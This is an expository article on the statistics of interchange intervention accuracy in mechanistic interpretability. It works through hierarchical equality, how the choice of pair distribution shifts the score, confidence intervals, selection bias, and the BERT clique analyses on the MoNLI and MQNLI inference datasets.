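# Estimating interchange intervention accuracy from sampled base and source pairs

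## What interchange intervention accuracy measures, and over which pairs

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for explanations of neural networks. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by describing its internal computation. The description is often a short algorithm with named steps, such as comparing two words, keeping the result, and then choosing an answer. A network can give all the right answers without following that algorithm, so researchers test the algorithm by altering the network's internal state and checking whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts.

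The alteration is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base input, and partway through replaces some of its internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input, the source input. The replaced part, called the site, may be one layer's output at one word, or a handful of artificial neurons, the units whose numerical values make up the state. The algorithm predicts the answer that the network should then give. IIA is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's answer matches the prediction.

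That share depends on which pairs one counts. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually test only a sample, and how they choose it affects both the precision of the score and its meaning. The toy problem of hierarchical equality is small enough to work out both effects by hand.

### One swap in the algorithm and in the network

Psychologists have long used the hierarchical equality task to test relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through a version in which each object is a pentagon, a square or a triangle. The obvious algorithm checks whether the left two objects are equal, whether the right two are equal, and then whether those two results agree.

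Suppose the base input is the sequence pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The left pair is equal and the right pair is unequal, so the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Its left pair is unequal and its right pair is equal, so the answer is also False. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses the right-hand result from the source, both relations are "equal" and the answer becomes True. This is a good test because the answer to both inputs is False, so a network cannot produce True by repeating its answer to the base or copying the answer to the source.

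Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand. It has eight input neurons, two for each of the four objects, followed by a hidden layer of eight more. The first four hidden neurons depend only on the left pair of objects and the last four only on the right pair. On the base input, two of the last four hold 1.494 and 0.123, the differences between the codes for triangle and square, and the other two hold zero. On the source input, whose right pair is two triangles, all four hold zero. The intervention runs the network on the base input, replaces the values of those four neurons with the zeros from the source input, and then computes the remaining layers. The network's answer changes from False to True, as the algorithm predicts.

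In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where the right-hand relation is represented, and it may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. DAS rotates the coordinate axes of a layer's state, copies the values along a few of the rotated axes from the source run into the base run, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, so that the swaps produce the algorithm's predicted outputs as often as possible.

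On a network trained to solve hierarchical equality, the best site that DAS found in the first layer scored 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60. The 1.00 is the best of three runs and was measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so it shows how well the search can fit those pairs. Fitting can mislead, since a learned site can even score higher than the network itself, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which varied the complexity of the map on this same task, reports that later layers are easier to align in untrained networks.

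### The quantity and its estimate

In the 2025 paper Geiger and colleagues define IIA as an expectation:

IIA = E over i drawn from P of 1[network's output under i = algorithm's output under ω(i)]

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. P is a probability distribution over interventions. With one site and one source, an intervention comes down to a base input b and a source input s. Write N(b, s) for the network's answer after the swap and A(b, s) for the algorithm's. The definition then reads

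IIA(P) = Σ P(b, s) · 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. P is now a pair distribution, a rule that says how often each pair occurs. It is as much a part of the definition as the network, the site and the algorithm are. Two researchers who agree on those three things and choose different pair distributions are measuring two different quantities.

For a given P, IIA is a fixed number. A researcher who cannot run every pair draws n of them from P, runs the swaps, counts k matches and reports k/n, an estimate that would differ slightly with another draw. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) bases its evaluation procedure on this distinction between the fixed value and its estimate. The evaluator first states a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, then works out how precisely a finite number of runs estimates the average over them.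 Asiaee's example varies how much each test swaps. The same formula supports a claim about mild disturbances of the network when each variable of the algorithm has a 10% chance of being exchanged, and about much more severe ones when the chance is 50%.

Within a single paper, the formula and the experiments can also use different distributions of pairs. The 2023 DAS paper defines IIA as a uniform average over every combination of base and source inputs. Its hierarchical equality experiments used 640,000 sampled pairs for training and 19,200 for testing, balanced so that True and False occurred equally often. The calculations below show a good reason for balancing, but the sample then estimates accuracy under the balanced distribution, which in general differs from the uniform average.

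### Average, universal and worst-case measures

IIA is a graded proxy for exact causal abstraction, a stricter relation. An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, relative to a given matching of their parts, if the two agree under every intervention in the stated class, so a single disagreement rules it out. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that their handmade network meets this condition, so its IIA is 1 under any pair distribution. Trained networks seldom meet it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, state the condition for all pairs of examples but say they do not expect real problems to satisfy it.

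Exact abstraction is stricter than IIA in a second way, because it requires agreement on every variable that the matching covers, including the intermediate ones. For example, after a swap of the right-hand relation, the left-hand relation has to keep its value. IIA measures agreement only on the final answer. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, conclude that even a perfect IIA does not certify causal abstraction in general, since the intermediate variables may still be wrong. Sampling more pairs does not solve this problem, which would remain even if one ran every pair.

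One can also grade the relation by its worst failure. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, take every allowed intervention under every setting of the background conditions, measure the distance between what the detailed model does and what the simple model predicts, and keep the largest distance. This distance is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact. If each answer is either right or wrong, a network that fails on one pair out of 6,561 has an IIA of 0.9998 under uniform pairs but a worst-case distance of 1, the same as a network that fails on every pair.

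Beckers and colleagues themselves think the worst case can be too strict, because the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare cases at the lower level. Someone who sets a room to 70°F is not thinking of superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. For models with probabilities, they therefore propose averaging over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each way is, and taking the worst case only over the high-level interventions. Like IIA, this compromise needs a stated distribution.

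The average is a reasonable measure of how well the algorithm describes the network's ordinary operation, provided that P resembles that operation. It is the wrong measure to support a claim that the network never departs from the algorithm, however precisely one estimates it.

### Counting the pair space

Three objects in four places give 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Any input can be the base and any can be the source, so there are 81² = 6,561 ordered pairs. If the researcher swaps both relations at once, taking each from its own source, there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Exchanging the base and source in the worked example gives a different ordered pair. The predicted output is still True, but now because both relations are "unequal".

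These numbers are small enough for a computer to check every case in moments, but they grow quickly with the number of objects. With ten objects instead of three, there are 10,000 inputs, 100 million pairs, and a trillion combinations with two sources. For a language model, the inputs are sentences, and no one can list them all.

The algorithm's prediction after a swap of the right-hand relation depends only on whether the base's left pair is equal and whether the source's right pair is equal, so the 6,561 base-source pairs fall into four cases. The network, however, receives the shapes themselves and could handle squares correctly and pentagons badly. Running many pairs from the same case helps to reveal such differences.

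Of the 6,561 pairs, 81 pair an input with itself and test very little. The swap replaces the state at the site with an identical copy, so the network gives its usual answer. Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that IIA restricted to such pairs is ordinary input-output accuracy. A network that solves the task scores 1 on them at any site.

### How the score depends on the pair distribution

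Pairs of an input with itself are an extreme case of something much more common. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly and contains a site that plays no causal role, so overwriting the site with anything leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher mistakenly proposes that this site holds the right-hand relation. What is the site's IIA?

After any swap, the network still gives the correct answer to the base input. That answer matches the algorithm's prediction exactly when the source's right-hand relation is the same as the base's. Three of the nine possible right-hand pairs are equal, so under uniform pairs the relation is "equal" with probability 1/3 and "unequal" with probability 2/3, independently for base and source. The two coincide with probability

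(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 ≈ 0.556.

The inert site therefore passes 3,645 of the 6,561 tests. It fails the remaining 2,916, where the algorithm predicts that the swap changes the output.

In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues use the term "impactful pairs" for pairs on which the algorithm predicts a changed output, and they single these out to isolate the causal effect of the intervention. The inert site scores 0 on impactful pairs alone. The difference between 0.556 and 0 is due only to the change in P, since the network, the site and the algorithm are the same.

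The 5/9 also applies only to three objects. With m equally likely objects, two neighbours match with probability 1/m, and the inert site scores (1/m)² + (1 − 1/m)². That is 0.82 for ten objects and 0.98 for a hundred. With many objects, an inert site looks nearly perfect because almost every pair is unequal, so almost every swap replaces "unequal" with "unequal". Balancing the data therefore made sense in the 2023 experiments, where the objects were random vectors. With objects drawn independently from a large stock, a uniform sample would have contained hardly any informative pairs.

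A site can also be wrong because it carries the network's finished answer, so that a swap makes the network output the source's answer. This output matches the prediction when the left-hand relations of base and source agree, which again happens with probability 5/9. Accuracy over impactful pairs can distinguish this site, which fully determines the output, from an inert one, which has no effect on it, but accuracy over uniform pairs cannot.

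| Pair distribution | Share of impactful pairs | Inert site | Site with the finished answer | Correct site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform over all 6,561 pairs | 4/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 1 |
| Half impactful, half not, uniform within each half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 1 |
| Impactful pairs only | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 1 |

The compromise measure of Beckers and colleagues gives another value for the inert site, 1/3, which is the worse of the accuracies for two high-level interventions. Setting the right-hand relation to "equal" agrees with a third of the base inputs, and setting it to "unequal" agrees with two thirds.

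It would be a mistake to conclude that one should always use impactful pairs and discard the rest. The others check that a swap leaves the answer alone when it ought to. Consider a site at which every swap between two different inputs flips the network's answer. It would score 1 on impactful pairs and fail every other pair except those of an input with itself. Reporting the two groups separately avoids the problem, since anyone can then recover the score for any mixture of them. If q is the share of impactful pairs, then

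IIA = q · (accuracy on impactful pairs) + (1 − q) · (accuracy on the others).

If a site scores 0.90 under uniform pairs and makes no errors on pairs where the answer should not change, then with q = 4/9 its accuracy on impactful pairs is 0.775. This lower figure is more relevant to the claim that the site controls the answer.

The same arithmetic helps interpret published scores. In the 2023 experiments on an algorithm that stores only the left-hand relation, every learned site in the third layer scored 0.50. A site with no effect on the output would get that score if the swapped relation changed on half the pairs. A site holding the finished answer would get it too if the other relation also changed on half the pairs. The third layer is the network's last hidden layer, so it could well contain something close to the finished answer, but the score alone cannot distinguish between these two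 explanations.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Once a researcher has fixed P and drawn a sample, the remaining uncertainty comes from the luck of the draw. The standard error measures its typical size. For n independently drawn pairs with an observed accuracy of p, it is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is 0.015. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 0.871 to 0.929. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew a fresh sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true IIA under P. Error bars in published figures often show a single standard error, and these contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how language models pick the largest of several numbers,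 reports mean IIA over 400 held-out test cases with error bars of one standard error.

The formula does not include the size of the pair space, so estimating an accuracy near 0.90 to within 0.01 takes about 3,460 independent pairs whether the space holds a hundred million pairs or far more. This makes sampling practical for estimating an average. Estimating accuracy within a subgroup to the same precision takes a larger sample, because only some of the sampled pairs belong to the subgroup. Of 400 uniformly sampled pairs in the three-object task, only about 178 are impactful, and an interval for those alone is about 50% wider than one for all 400 at the same accuracy.

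The approximation is poor near 0 and 1. If all 400 pairs succeed, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true accuracy could be below 1. Asiaee notes that right-or-wrong scores such as IIA allow exact binomial intervals, and here the exact 95% interval runs from 0.991 to 1. Asiaee also gives Hoeffding's bound, which is more conservative but holds for any score between 0 and 1. At 400 pairs, its margin is 0.068 either side. Both methods require the researcher to fix the number of pairs beforehand, so their guarantees don't hold if the researcher checks the result after every hundred pairs and stops when it looks good.

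Sampling works much less well for testing the universal claim. In the earlier example, the network fails on only one of 6,561 pairs. A sample of 3,460 independent draws is more than enough to estimate the average, but it has a 59% chance of missing that pair. A 95% chance of including it requires nearly 20,000 draws, about three times as many runs as testing every pair once.

All these figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share an input are not. If a researcher runs all 10,000 base and source pairs that 100 inputs can form, the estimate still averages over the random variation in only 100 inputs, and a single unusual input appears in 199 of the pairs.

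## Testing every pair in a dataset: BERT on the MoNLI inference task, 2020

A researcher who runs every possible pair has no sampling error to estimate. Geiger, Richardson and Potts did this for a dataset of 2,678 examples in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), which took about 7 million swaps. This was practical at only one site, which they chose from 36 candidates after running a random selection of swaps at each. They then searched the results for subsets of the data on which every swap had worked. The count is exact, but selecting the site and the subsets in this way affects what one can conclude from it.

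### The task and the proposed variable

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second. The Monotonicity NLI dataset (MoNLI) was built from sentences in an older dataset, SNLI, by replacing one noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but the reverse does not follow. The word "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain such a negation and 1,476 do not. Every pair of sentences appears in both orders, so half of the examples are labeled "entailment" and half "neutral".

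A short algorithm solves the task. It finds which of the two nouns is more general, stores the result in a variable called *lexrel* (for lexical relation), reverses the result if the sentences contain "not", and returns the answer. If the algorithm runs on a base input but takes *lexrel* from a source input, the answer changes exactly when the two examples have opposite relations. These are the impactful pairs, and they make up exactly half of the pair space.

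The network was BERT, a language model that represents each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and revises the vectors over 12 layers. After training on SNLI alone, it correctly classified 94.4% of the examples without negation but only 2.2% of those with negation, which it treated as if "not" were missing. Further training on negated examples raised its accuracy on negation to 90.0%, measured on examples with nouns that this training had not included. The swaps used the retrained network.

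### Choosing one of 36 sites

The candidate sites were the vectors at three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers, 36 in all. The tokens were the replaced noun in the premise, its counterpart in the hypothesis, and a marker at the start of the input from which BERT computes its answer. Simple classifiers trained to read *lexrel* from the vectors succeeded at 34 of the sites, so they did little to narrow the choice of site. Their success also doesn't show that BERT uses *lexrel* at those sites, because a network may carry information that it never uses.

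Running every pair at every site would have taken about 258 million swaps. Instead, randomly chosen swaps were run at each site, and the site whose successes showed "the most clustering" was selected. The paper gives no formula for clustering. The selected site was the third-layer vector at the hypothesis noun, where all 2,678² = 7,171,684 ordered pairs were then run.

### Graphs and cliques

Geiger and colleagues summarise these results with a graph instead of an average. Each example is a point, and an edge joins two examples if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions and BERT answers both examples correctly without a swap. The last condition is equivalent to requiring the swap to work when each example is paired with itself.

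A clique is a set of points in which an edge joins every pair. If a set of examples forms a clique, every swap within the set agrees with the algorithm, whichever example is the base, so IIA on that set is exactly 1 under any pair distribution. If all 2,678 examples formed one clique, IIA on the whole dataset would also be exactly 1.

Finding the largest clique in a big graph is computationally hard, so the paper uses a greedy search. It calls an edge causal if the swaps the edge represents change BERT's answer, which on this task means that the two examples have opposite relations. The search starts from the full graph and repeatedly discards the example with the fewest causal edges, until every remaining example has at least a set minimum number of them. It then repeatedly discards the example with the fewest edges of any kind until only a clique is left. The search was run with minimums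 from 1 to 10, and the best results were kept.

The paper reports separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset. The largest accounts for 9,604 of the 7 million ordered pairs. Larger cliques may well exist, since the search never restores a discarded example. The paper also states that its results do not show BERT departing from the algorithm outside these cliques.

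The largest clique contains only 13 of the 69 distinct hyponyms (more specific words) in MoNLI. If all 69 were equally common, 98 random examples would include about 52 of them. Unequal frequencies lower that figure, but not to 13. The authors conclude that the clique reflects a coherent area of meaning.

Every swap between examples in a clique must succeed. This limits how much of the dataset a clique can cover, because one failed swap is enough to keep two examples out of the same clique. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) treats this as a trade-off between how many inputs a set of algorithms explains and how accurately it explains them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement to 98% of the edges.

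### The comparison with random edges

To judge whether 98 is a large number, Geiger and colleagues imagine a graph with the same 2,678 points in which a fair coin decides each edge. A set of k points has k(k − 1)/2 possible edges, and all of them must be present, so the expected number of cliques of size k among n points is

C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the conclusion drawn from it is correct. The expected number is about 575 for cliques of 17, 0.65 for 18, 9 × 10⁻⁸ for 20 and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ for 21. The largest clique in such a graph would thus usually have 17 or 18 members. For a clique of 98, the expected number is around 10⁻¹²⁵⁰.

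In one respect, the comparison overstates the clique size expected by chance. An edge requires two successful swaps, so if each swap produced a random answer, an edge would appear at most a quarter of the time, and the largest clique would have about ten members.

The problem is the assumption that the edges are independent. At an inert site, overwriting the vector never changes BERT's answer. If BERT answers two examples correctly and they have the same relation, the algorithm predicts no change in either direction, and no change occurs, so an edge joins them. All correctly answered examples with the same relation therefore form a clique. Each relation covers 1,339 examples, so a network that made no mistakes would have two cliques of 1,339 at an inert site. At 90% accuracy, the cliques would still have about 1,200 members each.

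The inert site's graph has almost exactly as many edges as the coin-toss graph, about half of those possible, but its edges form two solid blocks. This is why the paper requires causal edges. At an inert site, every swap between correctly answered examples with opposite relations fails, so no clique there can contain a causal edge.

The requirement rules out inert sites but not a site that holds the finished answer. The start marker's last vector, one of the 36 candidates, is such a site, so swapping in the source's vector there makes BERT give the source's answer. The algorithm predicts the same result when neither example contains negation or when both do. The correctly answered examples without negation therefore form a clique of up to 1,476, and about half of its edges are causal.

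| Graph, if BERT answers every example correctly | Share of possible edges present | Largest clique | Causal edges in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.50 | 17 or 18 | Almost certainly |
| Inert site | 0.50 | 1,339 | None |
| Site with the finished answer | 0.51 | 1,476 | About half |
| Site that holds *lexrel* | 1.00 | 2,678 | About half |

Ranking the sites by largest clique would have put the start marker's last vector far ahead of the site the authors chose. Their clustering measure must have depended on something other than clique size, or the partial graphs were too sparse to show the pattern. To rule out that a site merely stores the finished answer, a clique has to mix examples with and without negation, since copying the source's answer always fails when only one example in a pair contains negation.

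The same mixture would help test another rival explanation, which is that the chosen site, at the hypothesis noun and early in the network, might hold little more than that noun's identity. Take a base input that goes from "elm" to "tree" and a source input that goes from "tree" to "pine", neither with negation. Importing "pine" gives "elm" to "pine", which is neutral, and the reverse swap gives "tree" to "tree", which is an entailment. Both results match the algorithm, although the site holds no relation. Such swaps match within one family of words but not across families, so a site like this would also produce cliques limited to a narrow vocabulary. They also fail to match under negation, where the algorithm predicts an entailment but "not an elm" does not entail "not a pine".

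Later work gives this explanation some support. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to a BERT model trained on MoNLI. They found a subspace of the start marker's ninth-layer vector that scored 1.00 for lexical entailment, measured on training pairs and taken from the best of three runs. Splitting the subspace into separate representations of words scored up to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace, which had looked like a representation of entailment, was a data structure holding the identities of the two words. They studied a different site in a separately trained network, so their result does not settle what the 2020 site contained, but it shows that a network that stores the words can still get a perfect score for *lexrel*.

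The size of a random graph's largest clique depends on how its edges are arranged. Classically, if each pair of n points is connected independently with the same probability p, the largest clique grows like 2 log n / log(1/p). *Super-logarithmic cliques in dense inhomogeneous random graphs* (McKinley, 2019) lets the probability vary with the kinds of points involved. The largest clique can then grow like the square root of n, and it grows in proportion to n if points of some common kind always connect to one another, as at an inert site.

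The percentage of a dataset inside the largest clique can therefore depend on the dataset's size. If each edge is decided by a coin toss, the largest clique among 100 examples has 9 or 10 members, nearly a tenth of the total, but among 2,678 examples it covers less than 1%. At an inert site, the largest clique covers about half the examples however many there are. The 98 examples are 3.7% of MoNLI, but one can't compare this with a percentage from a dataset of another size without knowing how the edges are arranged.

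A more informative baseline keeps the real inputs, with all their shared words and relations, and changes the network or the site. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model without task training as the baseline for another inference task, MQNLI. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) changes the site in its test of a published account of how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence, with 200 pairs for each of three training runs. Swaps at the components named in that account produced the predicted answer 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the version of the model. Swaps at randomly chosen components did so 1% to 4% of the time. Nearly all the pairs were therefore probably impactful, since swaps at an inert site would still produce the predicted answer on any pair that was not.

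### Bias from choosing the best site

Screening many sites and keeping the best raises a separate problem, which affects ordinary accuracy scores and cliques equally. Suppose that 36 sites all have a true IIA of 0.70, and a researcher scores each on its own 400 independent pairs. The standard error of each score is √(0.70 × 0.30/400) = 0.023. By luck, some sites will score above 0.70 and others below, and the researcher picks the highest.

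Hu and Tang (2026) give the size of this bias in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's score is too high on average by the standard error times the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. That expected maximum is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.12 for 36. Here the bias is 2.12 × 0.023 ≈ 0.049, so the best site will show an accuracy of about 0.75.

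The usual 95% confidence interval for a score of 0.75 on 400 pairs runs from about 0.71 to 0.79, which leaves out the true value. The 95% guarantee applies to a site chosen in advance, but here the researcher chose the site based on the scores.

The bias is smaller when the sites' true accuracies differ, because more of the winner's lead is then real. If the true accuracies of the 36 sites were spread around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the overstatement would be about 0.01 by Hu and Tang's formula. The bias is also smaller if the researcher tests every site on the same 400 pairs, to the extent that a hard set of pairs lowers all the scores together. Researchers seldom know the true spread beforehand, so measuring the winner again is safer than arguing that the bias must be small.

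The remedy is to score the chosen site on fresh pairs. Another 400 would add less than 3% to the 14,400 swaps already run for screening, and would give an estimate centred on 0.70. This estimate still has sampling error. In Hu and Tang's experiments with language models that rewrote their own instructions, scoring on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the same bias in public rankings of language models by picking the leader on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The leader's first score was off by 2.38 points on average.

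Building the fresh pairs from inputs that weren't used to choose the site is better still, because quirks in a few inputs that helped a site get chosen could raise its score again. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this in a study of language models' explanations of their own decisions. It selects a layer on a development set, using a criterion that ignores the effects of interventions, and fixes that choice before using the test set.

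The MoNLI study used partial tests only to choose a site, then replaced their results with a complete count, so luck in drawing the pairs could not inflate the final result for that site. The partial tests may still have missed a better site. And if the 2,678 examples are treated as a sample from a larger population of sentences, the site may have been chosen partly because it suited these particular examples.

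Searching for cliques is a further round of selection. Neuroscientists use the terms circular analysis and double dipping for selecting part of a dataset by its results and then testing that part on the same data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives dividing subjects into subgroups as a typical case. The accuracy inside a clique is 1 by construction, so it is no evidence that swaps between new examples using the same 13 words would succeed. Testing that would require writing down the rule for membership, generating new examples that satisfy it, and running the swaps.

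### What full enumeration supports

The outcome of every swap that MoNLI allows is known at the chosen site, so any accuracy computed from those outcomes is exact for this network and dataset and needs no confidence interval. Researchers who disagree about which pair distribution matters can also use these outcomes to compute the IIA under any distribution over these examples, whether uniform or limited to impactful pairs, without running the network again.

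Enumeration can also show that a claim holds for every pair, which a sample cannot do. Here, all 9,604 swaps within the largest clique gave the predicted answer. A few thousand independent pairs would have been enough to estimate an average, far fewer than the 7 million swaps tested.

The count is exact only for the sentences in MoNLI. The examples were written by hand and those that sounded unnatural were removed, so MoNLI is not a random sample from any defined population, and its 69 hyponyms are a small part of English. BERT's additional training also used examples drawn from a pool of 1,002 negated examples, all of which are included in the 7 million pairs. The count therefore mixes sentences that BERT may have learned from with sentences that were new to it, and BERT's accuracy on new sentences alone could be lower.

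## Testing all pairs of 1,000 sampled inputs: BERT on the MQNLI inference task, 2021

MoNLI has only 2,678 examples, so Geiger, Richardson and Potts could run every pair. The Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI) corpus has about 570,000, which form about 325 billion ordered pairs at each site, so in 2021 Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples and ran all 1,000,000 ordered pairs of those. A million independent pairs would fix an average to within a tenth of a percentage point. The average over these pairs is much less precise because they share only 1,000 inputs, which could easily be a little easier or harder than the rest of the corpus.

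### The task and the design

A template generates the sentences in MQNLI. Each has a subject, a verb and an object, with a quantifier such as "every" or "no" before each noun. Some also have adjectives, an adverb or a negation. Each pair of premise and hypothesis is labeled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", the last of which MoNLI doesn't use. For example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread".

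The algorithm that labels the examples compares the matching words of the two sentences, then combines the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. Any of the intermediate relations, such as the one between the two object phrases, could also be a variable inside the network. Suppose the premise and hypothesis of the base input both read "every baker eats some bread", so the answer is "entailment". In the source input, the object is an "idea" in the premise and a more specific "odd idea" in the hypothesis. If the algorithm uses the source input's relation between objects in the base input, its answer becomes "neutral", because bakers who eat bread need not eat odd bread.

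Geiger and colleagues report results for 13 such relations. They tested each one separately, using an algorithm that stores only that relation. For each relation, they tried dozens of sites, which were the vectors at the relevant words and at BERT's special markers in successive layers. They ran a million swaps at each site.

The sample included only inputs that the network answered correctly, so the 1,000 pairs of an input with itself always succeed. These pairs are a thousandth of the grid and raise an average of 0.8 by only 0.0002. The filter also limits the score to pairs in which the network answers both inputs correctly. If the sampled inputs resemble the test set, where BERT is right 88.5% of the time, such pairs are about 78% of all ordered pairs. For the weaker network in the study, which is right 46.3% of the time, they are about 21%. The two networks' scores therefore describe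 different sets of inputs.

### Results for BERT and the BiLSTM

The weaker network was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads text word by word in both directions. It started from random weights, while BERT had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Without that training, the BERT architecture reached only about 49% on MQNLI.

As in the MoNLI study, the main score is the size of the largest clique, within which every swap succeeds and at least one pair must be impactful. For each relation, the paper reports the best result over all the sites tried.

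| Relation tested | BERT: largest clique out of 1,000 | BiLSTM: largest clique out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the object phrases | 383 | 7 |
| Between the negations | 214 | 7 |
| Between the object adjectives | 141 | 9 |
| Between the subject quantifiers | 131 | 7 |
| Between the subject adjectives | 67 | 25 |
| Between the subject nouns | 55 | 12 |

BERT's best result came from the fourth-layer vector at the premise's object adjective. Across all 13 relations, BERT's cliques ranged from 55 to 383 examples, while the BiLSTM's ranged from 4 to 25. Chance in drawing the 1,000 examples could not plausibly explain the difference between 383 and 7.

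The training data for both networks included labeled pairs of matching phrases as well as whole sentences, so both had learned from labels for the intermediate relations. Without these extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. Because BERT was trained on these labels, the study doesn't show that it discovers the relation between object phrases by itself. The same training was not enough to produce a comparable result in the BiLSTM.

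Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 alternative variables, each made by adding one word to the two object phrases or by leaving out one or two. All of them gave smaller cliques, from 88 to 372 examples, which the researchers count as further support for the original variable. Most of the gaps are wide, but the closest alternative, which adds the premise's subject noun, falls short by only 11 examples in 1,000. The order of these two could well be different in a new sample, because each clique size is the largest found across many sites and the paper doesn't estimate how much the sizes would vary with another 1,000 examples.

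The study also maps each site's average success rate over impactful pairs. This average is an IIA, and statisticians have a well-developed theory of how precise such averages are.

### Base effects, source effects and a remainder

Let Y(b, s) be 1 if the swap with base b and source s gives the predicted answer, and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the n inputs are independent draws from some population, and let p be the IIA over pairs from that population. Some inputs do better than others as bases, and some do better as sources. Define

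α(b) = average of Y(b, s) over all sources s in the population, minus p

β(s) = average of Y(b, s) over all bases b in the population, minus p

γ(b, s) = Y(b, s) − p − α(b) − β(s).

Here α is the base effect and β the source effect. The remainder γ is whatever depends on the particular combination. Rearranging the last line gives

Y(b, s) = p + α(b) + β(s) + γ(b, s).

The base effects average to zero over the population, and so do the source effects. For any fixed base, the remainder averages to zero over all sources, and for any fixed source it averages to zero over all bases. The three parts are therefore uncorrelated when the base and the source are separate draws, and their variances add up to the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome:

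p(1 − p) = σα² + σβ² + σγ².

Hoeffding introduced this kind of decomposition in 1948 for U-statistics, which are averages of some quantity over all pairs, triples or larger groups from a sample. The textbook version ignores the order of the two inputs in a pair, so applying it here requires first averaging the outcomes for the two orders. If the average also includes pairs of an input with itself, as the MQNLI grid does, it is called a V-statistic. With 1,000 inputs the difference is negligible.

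In the full grid, each input is the base in n of the n² pairs and the source in another n. Its base effect therefore enters the average with weight n/n² = 1/n, and so does its source effect:

grid average = p + (1/n) Σ [α(i) + β(i)] + (1/n²) ΣΣ γ(i, j).

The first sum has n independent terms. The double sum has n² terms, and two of them are uncorrelated unless they belong to the same pair or to a pair and its mirror. The variance of the grid average is thus approximately

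V = (σα² + σβ² + 2c)/n + σγ²/n²,

where c is the covariance between the base effect and the source effect of the same input. Correlation between mirrors could at most double the last term, which is usually tiny anyway.

The first term shrinks with the number of inputs, and only the last shrinks with the number of pairs. For a large grid, the first term is nearly the whole variance unless the input effects cancel or are close to zero. To halve the standard error, a researcher needs four times as many inputs, and so sixteen times as many swaps if every pair is run.

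Some studies use one set of inputs as bases and a different set as sources. For n bases and k sources, *Trade-offs in Large-Scale Distributed Tuplewise Estimation and Learning* (Vogel, Bellet and colleagues, 2019) gives the variance as σα²/n + σβ²/k + σγ²/(nk). There is no covariance term because no input has both roles. The smaller set tends to contribute most of the error. When the two kinds of effect are equally large, the error depends mainly on nk/(n + k), which *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) calls the effective sample size. It is 500 for 1,000 bases and 1,000 sources, but only 99 for 100 bases and 10,000 sources, although both designs take a million swaps.

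### Why a million pairs can be worth 2,000

Suppose that IIA is 0.8, that base effects and source effects each have a variance of 0.04 and are uncorrelated, and that the remainder has a variance of 0.08. These add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, as they must. With 1,000 inputs,

V = (0.04 + 0.04)/1,000 + 0.08/1,000,000 ≈ 0.00008,

so the standard error is about 0.0089. Someone who treated the million pairs as independent would compute √(0.16/1,000,000) = 0.0004 and report a confidence interval 22 times too narrow. To get a standard error of 0.0089 from independent pairs takes 0.16/0.00008, or about 2,000 of them.

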